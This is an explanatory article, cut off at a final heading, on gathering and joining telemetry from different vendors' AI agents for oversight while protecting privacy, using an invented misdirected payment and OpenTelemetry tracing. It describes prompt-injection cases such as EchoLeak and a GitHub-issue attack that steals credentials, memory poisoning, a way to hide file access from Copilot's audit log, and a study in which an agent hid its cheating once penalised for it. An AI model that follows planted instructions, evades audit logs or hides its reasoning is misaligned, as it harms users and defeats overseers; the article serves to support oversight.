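# Collecting telemetry from AI agents of different vendors for oversight, and protecting privacy

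## What is agent telemetry, and who can see what an agent does?

Agent telemetry is the data that AI agents, and the software around them, send out about their operation while they work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with limited human supervision. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about flights, while an agent would find the flight, book it, pay for it and add it to the calendar. The word "telemetry" was in use before AI agents existed. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from an open-source software monitoring project, uses it for any data that a system emits about its behaviour. Engineers mostly use such data to find faults.

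Agent telemetry has a second use, oversight, which means finding out what an agent did, for whom, and how it turned out. Organisations now run agents from several vendors at once, the agents hand work to each other, and each vendor records different things in a different form. This makes oversight harder than it would be if one company built the agent, ran it and owned every service it touched.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the companies involved with an agent by role. A developer builds the model or the software around it. A deployer operates the agent and offers it to users. The deployer need not be the developer, as when Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its own products. A tool provider runs an outside service that the agent calls, such as an airline's booking site or a bank's payment interface, and a compute provider supplies the hardware. One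 company can have several of these roles. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the last action.

### Metadata and content

The records of an agent's run contain operational metadata and content. Operational metadata describe the run: the time, which agent ran, the model version, the tool it called, the permission it used, and whether the call succeeded. Content is the text and data involved: the user's prompt, the arguments the agent passes to a tool, what the tool returns, and the model's reasoning and answer.

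That distinction is less clear in practice, because a file name such as "Redundancies_March.xlsx" reveals the task to anyone who sees it. So does a web address that contains a search query, or a call to a tool named after a fertility clinic.

Vendors differ in which data they count as content and which as metadata. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exports the length of a prompt but not its text, and replaces the names of tools that users have connected themselves with the placeholder "mcp_tool". It exports file paths, web addresses and commands only if someone opts in. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, exports users' email addresses, the paths of folders they have connected, and error messages, whatever the setting for content, according to *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. An error message can repeat part of the request that caused it. Microsoft's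 standard audit log includes the names and addresses of files that its Copilot assistants open. Because a file path counts as content in one product and metadata in another, an organisation that asks all its vendors for "metadata only" will get quite different data from each.

### A payment that goes wrong

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant, which her company rents from vendor A, to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant finds the invoice but has no access to the company's bank account, so it delegates the payment to a finance agent from vendor B. The finance agent looks up the supplier and calls the bank's payment tool, and the bank transfers 4,800 euros. The assistant tells the employee that the invoice is paid. Three weeks later the supplier asks where the money is, and it turns out to have gone to the wrong account.

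The employer has the most reason to find out what happened. It knows the employee and owns the invoice, but it operated neither agent, so it depends on what the vendors export for everything in between. Microsoft's audit log, for example, records which user worked with which agent, when, in which application, with which model, and which files the assistant opened, but it includes only ID numbers for the messages. In its guidance on Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Microsoft states that the audit log leaves out the text of the conversation and keeps only a transcript ID, though a separate Microsoft product attempts to retrieve the text. To get records on other companies' AI applications into the same log, the employer has to switch on a pay-as-you-go service, and those records last 180 days. Anthropic's office agent sends nothing to the employer's monitoring tools until an administrator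 enters a destination address.

The employer also has to trust that the vendor's log is complete. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a method, published by Zack Korman in August 2025, for making Copilot open a file and use its contents while leaving the file's name out of the audit event. Microsoft eventually fixed this. An employer would probably not have noticed the problem from its own log, because the log looked the same as if nobody had opened the file.

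Vendor A can see far more because it deploys the agent, so every input and output passes through its systems, including the employee's request, the text of the invoice and the message to vendor B. But it may no longer have these records three weeks later. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to collect or store this material out of respect for privacy, and that deployers increasingly promise business customers that they won't. When they wrote, one such "no-logging" offer, from Google, kept logs for 72 hours.

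Vendor A also can't look inside vendor B's agent. Agents from different vendors can exchange tasks over a shared protocol such as A2A (Agent2Agent) without revealing their internal memory, proprietary logic or how their tools work. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this as a privacy benefit. It especially benefits vendor B, but it also means that when vendor A's assistant gets back the equivalent of "paid", vendor A can't check whether that is true.

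Vendor B can see the request as it arrived, its own agent's lookup of the supplier, the call to the bank and the bank's reply, but not the conversation that led to the request. If the assistant sent the wrong account number, the finance agent may still have done its job correctly.

The bank sees one payment instruction with valid credentials, an ordinary amount and an existing account. It may not know that an agent sent the instruction unless somebody tells it.

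The cloud provider, on whose machines the agents run, is furthest away. Chan and colleagues think that compute providers could notice very large deployments of agents, since these use up a lot of computing power. One supplier payment is nowhere near that. (If the cloud provider is also vendor A or vendor B, as it may well be, it has that vendor's view too.)

The wrong account number could have got in at several points, and a different party holds the text that would settle each one:

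| Where the wrong number came in | Who has the text that would show it |
|---|---|
| The employee typed it | Vendor A; the employer only if it captures prompts |
| It stood in the invoice | Vendor A, from what the assistant read; the employer, if the file is unchanged |
| The assistant garbled it when delegating | Vendor A as sender, vendor B as recipient |
| The finance agent looked up the wrong supplier | Vendor B |
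| The finance agent garbled it when calling the bank | Vendor B as sender, the bank as recipient |

No single party can check every row of the table. Vendor B can clear itself by showing that its agent passed on the number it received, but it can't show whether the mistake came from the employee, the invoice or the assistant.

Pooling the metadata from all five parties would not be enough to find the error either, because the error is in one argument of one tool call, and arguments count as content. Every operation in this run succeeded, so the pooled records would show an assistant opening a file, a delegation, a lookup, a call to a payment tool and a completed transfer, all in the right order and with the right permissions.

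### The case for collecting it

Chan and colleagues use the term "visibility" for the missing information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They argue that using an agent removes the person who would otherwise have noticed a problem. An agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anybody looks, and its user may lack the expertise to spot a malfunction. Some harms are also too spread out to see in any one case. A slightly biased hiring agent may look fine in each decision, with the pattern visible only across many companies and several years. Other harms arise from interactions between agents, as with the automated trading programs in the 2010 flash crash, or from agents that start other agents.

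Testing before release does not deal with this, they argue, because users and deployers later connect new tools and give the agent new instructions. And societies already monitor those they delegate to. For example, employers supervise staff, shareholders have company accounts audited, and citizens file freedom-of-information requests.

The paper proposes three kinds of measure. An **agent identifier** is a mark on an agent's output that shows others they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. On a request to a bank, it could simply be an extra line in the header. The designers have to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. The identifier can also come with what the paper calls an agent card, which might list the underlying model, the agent's permissions, past incidents, and the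 user and companies responsible. With an identifier on a payment, the bank would know that vendor B's agent had sent it and whom to contact. The bank could also turn away agents without one. Identifiers work less well when an agent skips the bank's programming interface and clicks through the website as a person would.

**Real-time monitoring** means checking an agent's activity as it happens and stepping in when something looks wrong. Because agents act quickly, software will do most of the checking. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. Chan, in a blog summary of *Visibility into AI Agents*, gives the example of flagging transactions above a certain amount for the user to review. That might have saved the 4,800 euros, if the threshold was low enough and the employee checked the account number against the invoice rather than simply approving the payment.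 Monitoring can also work without a log, much as a message filter can delete abuse without storing the chat, which matters to customers who want no record kept. But it only catches problems that can be recognised on the spot, and a routine payment to a plausible account is hard to recognise as a mistake.

The last of the three is **activity logs**, records of certain inputs and outputs that deployers and tool providers keep for later. Only these logs could show how the wrong number got in. Chan and colleagues want both deployers and tool providers to consider keeping them, since the deployer's log is better for explaining the agent's behaviour and the tool provider's is better for seeing what effect the agent had. Logs can range from brief summaries to a full record of everything the agent did. To catch harms that develop slowly, a company may have to keep them long after the agent has stopped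 running.

The paper sets out options but explicitly does not advocate implementing them immediately, because the measures and their side effects need more study. It argues mostly by analogy and does not report a trial. The analogy with supervising staff is also flawed, as Chan and colleagues point out. If agents do a large share of what people used to do, information about agents is more or less information about their users, and it is held by a few deployers, where a government or the deployer itself could abuse it. They therefore propose matching the amount of data collected to the risk of the activity. Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs, though this would not be enough in the case of the misdirected payment.

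### What practitioners reported in 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), spent part of 2025 asking practitioners what gets in the way of monitoring AI systems after release. NIST's *New Report* announced the outcome on 9 March 2026 under the number NIST AI 800-4. For that document, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, used three workshops from April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and a review of 87 papers that closed in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and the excerpts from the papers by theme. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

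- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether the output is clear and good
- security: whether it stands up to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: what it does to human flourishing

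The three workshops are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but weaker evidence of how serious the problems are. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings, the quotations are only near-verbatim, and nobody counted how often a log was missing when someone needed it. Total attendance adds up to 216 people in one place and is given as "over 250" in another.

The misdirected payment would come under functionality, and under security too if someone had tampered with the invoice. Fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure, which Rao and colleagues list as an operational barrier, would make it harder to investigate. When the parts of a system run in different places, their logs are scattered too and are hard to gather. Citing a paper by Biswas, they add that no one can record the state of all the agents at the same instant, because messages take time to travel.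 One workshop participant asked for "cross-provider standardization", a common layer on which security and monitoring would work the same way for every vendor.

Even with a common format, companies might not hand the records over. Rao and colleagues describe information sharing in the field as immature, and their participants wanted to know what a company should report up the supply chain and what it should report down. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer checks and passes the information back. One participant said of third-party applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Companies are reluctant to share partly because much of the information is proprietary and there is little reward for reporting an incident. Pratt and Tanjaya, whose work Rao and colleagues cite, add that activity logs may contain personal data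 that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that its privacy promises to business customers may rule out sharing the rest.

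## What should be recorded about each run of an agent?

Even if every company in the payment case handed over its records, they would contain only what somebody had decided to capture before the run began. Gaps are hard to fill later because the web page an agent read may have changed, and the same model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. So it makes sense to start with the questions an overseer will have to answer, then choose the fields needed to answer them.

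| Question | Field | Kind | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and when? | Agent identity and deployer | Metadata | Nobody knows whom to ask |
| | Versions of the model, surrounding software and standing instructions | Metadata | Investigators can't tell whether an update caused the fault |
| | Time, and identifiers for task, run and step | Metadata | Nobody can put the steps in order or match them with another company's records |
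| For whom? | User and organisation, as a code | Metadata | Nobody can find the person who gave the instruction or suffered the harm |
| | Chain of delegation | Metadata | The trail ends at the last agent |
| With whose permission? | Identity the agent used for this call | Metadata | An agent using an employee's login looks like the employee |
| | Permission in force, with its limits | Metadata | A permitted mistake looks the same as a breach of access rules |
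| On what? | Tool and operation | Metadata | The kind of action is unknown |
| | Arguments of the call | Content | The wrong account number is invisible |
| | What the agent had read: prompts, documents, memory | Content | Nobody can tell a bad source from a bad reading of it |
| | Reasoning trace | Content | There is less evidence of why the agent acted |
| With what result? | Status | Metadata | Failed attempts look like completed actions |
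| | The tool's reply and the actual effect | Content | "Success" is all anyone knows |
| Who approved it? | The person or rule, and the time | Metadata | A human decision looks the same as an automatic one |
| | What the approver saw | Content | Nobody can tell whether the approver could have caught the error |

Vendors use different names for these fields, though OpenTelemetry publishes shared ones.

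The version needs separate numbers for the model, the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's prompts and passes its output to tools) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because a change to any of them can change how the agent behaves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after somebody changed its system prompt. A log with only the model's name would not have shown that change.

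Permissions are easily confused with approvals. A permission is standing, such as one that lets the finance agent pay known suppliers up to a certain amount, while an approval is a decision about one action, made by a person or a rule. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident should contain, recommends that the report give both the autonomy that an agent's design allows and the autonomy it actually had at the time. The paper describes an agent that writes code exposing private data. A person might have approved that code, or the user might have let the agent run code unattended. The leak is the same, but in the first case the employer should look at how people review code, and in the second at why no review was required.

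Approvals are often kept in a different system, such as email or a ticket queue. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical context of an incident (what users and agents did, and how tasks or permissions changed) from its organisational context, which includes safeguards, oversight structures, and the routes for approval and escalation. Investigators need both, because even a perfect log from vendor B would not show that, say, the employer had raised the payment limit the week before to clear a backlog.

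When an agent operates a screen as a person would, a log entry might show only that it clicked on a certain region of a web page. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that investigators also need to know that the "approve" button was there.

### From the record to the cause

To prevent a repeat, an investigator also has to find out why the agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues designed a framework for this. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back to the working conditions and management behind it. The framework sorts causes into three groups.

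System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that is down or has more access than the task needs, or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its inputs. The agent can overlook something (observation), miss what it means for the task (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out a good choice badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

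One incident can have a cause in each group. Suppose the supplier's invoice shows both an old and a new account number (a contextual factor). The assistant picks the old one (a cognitive error), and its scaffolding never checks the number against the supplier file (a system factor). Each cause needs a different fix, possibly from a different company.

Ezell and colleagues then match kinds of information to the causes they can help identify. In condensed form:

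| Source | Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts; logs of the scaffolding | ✓ | | |
| | User prompts; outside information the agent read | | ✓ | |
| | Reasoning traces; responses and actions; log metadata | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, internal files such as code | ✓ | | |
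| | Exact settings; access to the model (mainly for re-running the incident) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tool information | Identity, version, possible actions, access requirements, state, errors | | ✓ | |

Log metadata here means information such as timestamps, identifiers and location. It bears on all three groups because investigators need it to connect the other records and to find proof, which is usually outside the metadata. They can use a version number to look for a faulty update in the change log. They can use the time and the tool's name to check what state the tool was in at that moment, such as whether the bank had an outage. The order of the steps shows whether the finance agent looked up the supplier before it paid or only afterwards, which could reveal a bad decision.

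The ticks are also slightly too simple. Ezell and colleagues link user prompts only to contextual factors, but nobody can tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for the components around it. Nobody knows before an incident which input will matter. Any email or web page can contain a hidden instruction, so a log that omits even one paragraph may omit the one that misled the agent. Investigators may also want to re-run the incident with the same model version and settings, which requires all the input the model received.

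A company can store all this and still limit who reads it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report could contain a redacted log, while the company keeps the complete log for investigators who ask for it.

Their case for complete logs rests on argument, since they didn't compare investigations that had full logs with ones that had partial logs. Some of the logged content, especially the reasoning trace, is also less reliable than it looks. They cite Baker and colleagues, who found an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat on a test plainly visible in its reasoning. But Baker and colleagues also found that penalising such thoughts in training can lead a model to hide the behaviour. They also cite Turpin and colleagues, who found that a written trace doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

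### What outsiders could not establish about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that was made public in 2025. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions, and Copilot, which had access to the inbox, would follow them and give away confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers at Aim Labs reported it.

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public information about this case, but could explain little of what went wrong. Under system factors, they could say that Copilot's scaffolding had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not why, because its design isn't public. Under contextual factors, they knew that the attacker's text was in the inbox, but not what kind of text would trigger the failure. Under cognitive errors, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish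 the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had recognised them and complied anyway.

The fix depends on which explanation is correct. If Copilot misidentified the email as a message from its user, it needs a better way to tell the two apart. But clearer labels on the email would change little if Copilot identified it correctly and followed its instructions anyway.

To decide between them, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning traces, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix. Without these, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it. Metadata alone would have helped little, because reading emails and writing answers is normal activity for an office assistant.

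### Provenance, memory and delegation

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, begins with a similar scenario. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise some GitHub issues. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The log records every tool call, and each one looks legitimate, but nothing in the log connects the file the agent read with the data it sent out.

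Chen and colleagues therefore propose a fuller audit entry for every tool call. Their sample entry records an agent reading one file in a project. It includes the user, model, tool and result, as well as the step of the agent's plan that the call belongs to, how many times the plan has changed since the user approved it, and which version of which rule allowed the call. It also has provenance labels, which show where data came from and where they went next. An investigator could use these labels to follow the credentials from the file to the outgoing request.

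The sample entry has a place for the rule that allowed the call, but no obvious place to name a person who allowed it. Chen and colleagues recommend storing hashes (short fingerprints of data) instead of raw content to protect privacy, but their sample includes the plain file path beside its hash. They call the entry illustrative and say that nobody has validated it in production. None of the ten security benchmarks they review tests whether an audit log is complete.

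Pustozerova and colleagues go further than Ezell and colleagues in three places because they are interested in attacks. They want to record everything an agent reads from and writes to its memory, the chain of delegation and the limits of trust along it, and the messages between agents. The memory matters because an attack and its effect can be in different runs. For example, someone might plant a false note in the assistant's memory in January that a supplier has changed banks. In March the assistant would use the note as if it were true, and the record of that run would look normal.

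Their list also includes the tokens that an agent uses to log in to tools. The sample entry by Chen and colleagues is safer in this respect, since it contains only a hash of the permission token. Anyone who got hold of a log with working tokens could use them to log in to the agent's tools.

The full list from Pustozerova and colleagues covers nearly everything, including all messages, all reasoning, and the exact arguments and replies of every tool call. They leave open which fields should be mandatory. They warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose secrets in its report, so they separate the evidence a company logs from what it later discloses.

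In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly capture inputs, outputs, timing and the context of a run, but capture reasoning and permissions less consistently. This is because software can observe a tool call as it happens, but someone has to build in the link between that call and the permission behind it. Records of exchanges between agents are also patchy. The methods are therefore weakest at recording who gave permission and the chain of delegation, which matter most when agents from several vendors work together.

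A longer log may still lack the evidence needed to answer a particular question. Wang and colleagues argue that whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the question, and that later analysis can't faithfully recover what the log left out. Some methods reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess rather than a record.

Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time and seeing which investigations then fail, to help settle which fields are worth having. This would separate essential fields from those that matter only sometimes and those that are redundant. They leave this experiment to future work, so for now any field list, including the one at the start of this section, is a reasoned guess.

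### A record of the payment

For the finance agent's call to the bank, vendor B might store the following. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC; lasted 0.8 seconds |
| Task | T-7731, shared with vendor A |
| Run and step | B-2209, step 2 (step 1 was the supplier lookup) |
| Agent | Finance agent, operated by vendor B |
| Versions | Model 5.1; software 4.2; system prompt 31 |
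| On behalf of | Employee E-1174 at the employer |
| Delegated by | Vendor A's office assistant, run A-5530 |
| Identity used at the bank | The employer's service account for agents, not the employee's login |
| Permission | Pay known suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each |
| Approval | No person; allowed by rule P-12, "supplier payments under 5,000 euros" |
| Tool and operation | Bank's payment interface, "create transfer" |
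| Arguments | Payee's name, account number, 4,800 euros, invoice number |
| Source of the account number | The assistant's message, not the supplier lookup |
| Result | Accepted; the bank's transfer number |
| Further content | Messages, lookup result and reasoning, in a separate store until 2 April |

From this record, the employer could learn within minutes that no person approved the payment, because it was 200 euros below the limit. The record would also show that the finance agent looked up the supplier but took the account number from the assistant's message. If the lookup returned a different number, vendor B would have a fault to explain, because its agent could have noticed the mismatch but paid anyway. If the lookup returned no number, the employer would next ask vendor A about the run identified in the record.

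The source of the account number is the hardest entry to produce, because software has to track where each value came from while the agent works. Prompting the model for the source afterwards would be easier, but its output might be plausible and wrong.

The last row also lets an overseer see that the content exists and when it will be deleted, without being able to open it.

### What to keep for every run

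Ezell and colleagues would start with complete logs and delete data later, while Wang and colleagues want to record the smallest set of fields that still answers the question. A compromise is to sort the fields into three levels and keep complete logs briefly, until it is clear which level applies.

The first level is metadata: the time and identifiers, the agent and versions, a code for the user, the chain of delegation, the identity used, the permission, the approval, the tool, and the status of the result. These fields are short and cheap to store, and investigators need them to find the other records. The metadata must also cover harmless steps. Opening an invoice carries no risk in itself, for example, but the agent may have picked up a wrong account number at that step.

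The case against recording these fields is that a user code, a tool name and a time for every step show when someone worked and on what, even if nobody reads a prompt. An organisation could leave out the user code for routine runs, but then it couldn't notify the people affected if it later discovered that an agent had been making the same mistake for months. It seems better to keep the code and store the key that links it to a person elsewhere. File paths and error messages should be treated as content, whatever a vendor calls them.

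Permission and approval take the most work to record, because somebody has to build the logging for them. They should still be on this level, because nobody can reliably work out months later what an agent had permission to do. The approval field also needs an explicit entry for "no person", because an empty field could mean either that nobody gave approval or that the approval wasn't recorded.

### What to keep for risky actions

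When an agent moves money, deletes data, sends information outside the organisation, publishes code or changes permissions, the deployer should also keep the tool call's arguments, the tool's reply, the passages and memory entries the agent relied on, and what any approver saw. Ezell and colleagues likewise suggest storing logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can use someone's account to buy things.

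These fields would settle the payment case, and they would reveal little new there, because the bank and the accounts department already have the payee, the amount and the account number. But a call that sends an email, for example, has the whole email as its argument, which is why arguments don't belong on the first level.

The main objection is that someone has to decide in advance what counts as risky. EchoLeak began when Copilot read an email, an action that no sensible list of risky ones would include. An attacker who knows the list can also avoid the actions on it, and Pustozerova and colleagues expect attackers to evade reporting rules in the same way. The deployer can judge the agent's access as well as its actions, and count any agent that reads mail from strangers and can open confidential files as risky all the time. That would have covered Copilot, but it would also cover most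 office assistants, and the second level would then no longer be much smaller than a complete log. The deployer probably has to choose between missing some risky behavior in the detailed records and storing a lot of content.

### What to keep only after an alert

The rest is complete conversations, whole documents, screen recordings, full copies of an agent's memory, and reasoning traces. This material contains the most personal information, and for nearly all runs nobody will ever need it. A deployer could choose to keep it only when a monitor or a person flags a problem. Wang and colleagues suggest a related approach, recording in finer detail once an agent's behaviour looks suspicious.

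Recording more detail after an alert helps with whatever the agent does next, but the cause usually comes before the alert. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a manipulated context may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident. Often no monitor raises an alert at all. In the payment case, the problem came to light when a supplier asked for his money. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI.

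So this level only works if a complaint counts as an alert and the deployer already has the material when the alert comes, which is the purpose of the short holding period. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar policy, with a default period that the company extends if an investigation needs it (the law may set a minimum). The supplier complained after three weeks, so 30 days would have been long enough, but the 72 hours in the Google offer that Chan and colleagues described would not have been.

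During the 30-day holding period, somebody could steal or misuse the complete logs. Some customers refuse to accept this risk and sign zero-retention agreements. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible, and propose that companies restrict who can get such agreements. A customer with one would have to keep the second level on its own systems, as far as the vendor lets it export those fields.

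Reasoning traces are the most debatable item on this level. Pustozerova and colleagues want all of them recorded, and in the framework of Ezell and colleagues they are relevant to every type of cause. For EchoLeak, they might have been the only way to choose between the two explanations. But they can repeat anything the user typed or the agent read, and they don't always accurately describe what the model did. For a wrong account number, comparing each agent's inputs with its outputs is easier and more reliable than reading its reasoning traces.

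## How are records from different vendors' agents joined?

In the invented payment record, the task identifier T-7731 is the entry that links vendor B's run to vendor A's. For both companies to have it, vendor A's software must create the identifier and send it with the request, and vendor B's software must copy it into its own records. OpenTelemetry, the open-source monitoring project, publishes a standard method for this. Engineers used it on ordinary web services before anyone applied it to AI agents.

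### From spans to a trace

The method has five steps:

1. When an agent starts an operation, such as a tool call, its software opens a span. A span is the record of one operation, with a start, an end and attributes (labelled facts such as the tool's name). Each span has its own identifier.
2. If that operation starts another one, the new span stores the identifier of the first as its parent.
3. All the spans of one task share a trace identifier, which the first system generates at random. Together they make up the trace.
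4. When an agent calls another company's system, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span along with the request. A web standard called W3C Trace Context defines the format, which is one extra line in the request's header. The receiving system puts the same trace identifier on its own spans and records the caller's span as their parent.
5. Each system sends its finished spans to a collector, a program that receives telemetry from many sources, converts or filters it, and passes it on to a database. Spans can arrive late and in any order, because the database groups them by trace identifier and rebuilds the order from the parent links.

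If everyone in the payment case did this, the employer could see one tree. T-7731 is a placeholder for a real trace identifier, which has 32 characters. `chat` is OpenTelemetry's name for a call to the model.

```
Trace T-7731
A1  invoke_agent office-assistant             vendor A
├── A2  chat                                  vendor A
├── A3  execute_tool open_invoice             vendor A
├── A4  chat                                  vendor A
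├── A5  invoke_agent finance-agent            vendor A (sends the task)
│   └── B1  invoke_agent finance-agent        vendor B (receives it)
│       ├── B2  chat                          vendor B
│       ├── B3  execute_tool find_supplier    vendor B
│       ├── B4  chat                          vendor B
│       └── B5  execute_tool create_transfer  vendor B
│           └── K1  POST /transfers           bank
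└── A6  chat                                  vendor A
```

Spans A5 and B1 describe the same delegation from both ends. A5 is slightly longer because it includes the messages' travel time. The bank's span, K1, is the least likely to arrive, since a bank has little reason to send its internal monitoring data to a customer's customer. Without K1, the transfer number in vendor B's record is the link to the bank's books.

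Even when the records share an identifier, the employer has to collect them in one place. Vendor B's spans normally go to vendor B's own monitoring system, so the employer needs both vendors to send their spans to its collector or hand them over on request.

Operators of busy systems also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. The system may select which traces to keep when an operation starts, before anyone can know that it will, for example, send a payment to the wrong account. A sample is enough for finding out why a service is slow, but an employer that wants at least the metadata of every run has to ask its vendors to turn sampling off for agents.

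### Shared names for what agents do

Even when spans arrive in the same format, their contents may not match. Two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call is, as Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing AI requests. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes "semantic conventions", lists of agreed names for operations and attributes.

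The names for agents include `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` (run an agent on a task) and `execute_tool` (call a tool). Two documents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, set out how strongly the project asks for each attribute:

| Level | Running an agent (`invoke_agent`) | Calling a tool (`execute_tool`) |
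|---|---|---|
| Required | Name of the operation; model provider | Name of the operation |
| Required in some cases | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID; requested model; type of error | Type of error |
| Recommended | Model that responded; number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) | Tool's name, type and description; ID of the call |
| Only if someone opts in | Standing instructions; messages in and out; definitions of available tools | Arguments and result |

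These requirements are low for oversight. A tool call can meet them without an attribute for the tool's name, although the span's title is supposed to include the name. Neither list includes an attribute for the user, the permission in force or an approval. Vendors can add their own attributes for these, but each will choose different names, which somebody then has to translate.

The required provider name can also be wrong. OpenTelemetry warns that it is based on the information available to the monitoring software and may not match the actual model provider. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, including Azure OpenAI, Gemini and platforms that host other companies' models. If vendor B's finance agent used OpenAI's client library to reach one of these, its spans might show `openai`. The model name and the server's address may reveal the mismatch. If a model's developer announced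 a fault, the employer could miss some of the affected runs by searching by provider alone.

The conventions leave out message text by default because it is sensitive and often large. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation, and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data. Developers can leave the text out, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere with only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry suggests putting text on spans mainly in settings such as testing, where there is little data and either no privacy rules apply or the storage complies with them. Anyone with access to the traces can read text stored on a span, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) notes.

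For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive text, the project recommends storing the text separately and keeping a reference to it in the record. An overseer could then follow the payment through both vendors without being able to read the employee's request, while an investigator with permission could use the reference to open the request. However, the document doesn't yet define a common format for these references and has only a "to do" note in its place. Even if vendors A and B both followed the recommendation, the employer would still need separate instructions for finding each vendor's text.

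### Conventions that are still changing

OpenTelemetry's working group on generative AI began in April 2024. Its conventions were still marked "Development" in August 2026, so names and structures can change. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository to revise them independently of its other conventions. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang, and Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* also found no tagged release after the move. The monthly summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) mention no release up to October, but they are very short and could have omitted one.

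Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganised how spans record conversations. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* recommends that tools that used version 1.36 or earlier keep their old format by default and offer the new one as an option. Two vendors could therefore both follow the conventions and still use different names for the same fact.

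A collector can convert different forms of generative AI telemetry into one. Datadog reported that OpenTelemetry's collector gained a function for this in May 2026. But a collector can only rename or convert what it receives, so it can't add a tool name or parent link that the vendor never recorded.

Some monitoring libraries depart from the conventions in ways that are harder to repair. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a May 2026 talk by an engineer at Datadog, ranked libraries by how closely they follow the newer format. OpenInference and Langfuse's adapters replaced the standard names with their own. Spring AI used the right names but stored every number as text, so a database would have to convert the token counts before adding them up. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the agent's span as attributes instead of giving each call its own span. In the payment case, that would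 remove B3 and B5 from the tree, and the bank's span would no longer have the call that caused it as its parent.

Groves calls this a personal ranking, and libraries change quickly, so some of the faults may already be gone. His more lasting point is that a wrong name usually produces no error message. Instead, the dashboard shows zero, which an overseer could easily mistake for a sign that nothing is wrong.

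He recommends looking at the raw spans and checking them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares telemetry with the conventions. Before signing a contract, an employer could do something similar by sending a harmless task through both vendors' agents and checking that each expected span arrives once, with the right parent. Monitoring software added to an agent that already reports its own activity can cause every step to be recorded twice, making one payment look like two.

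### Passing the identifier through MCP and A2A

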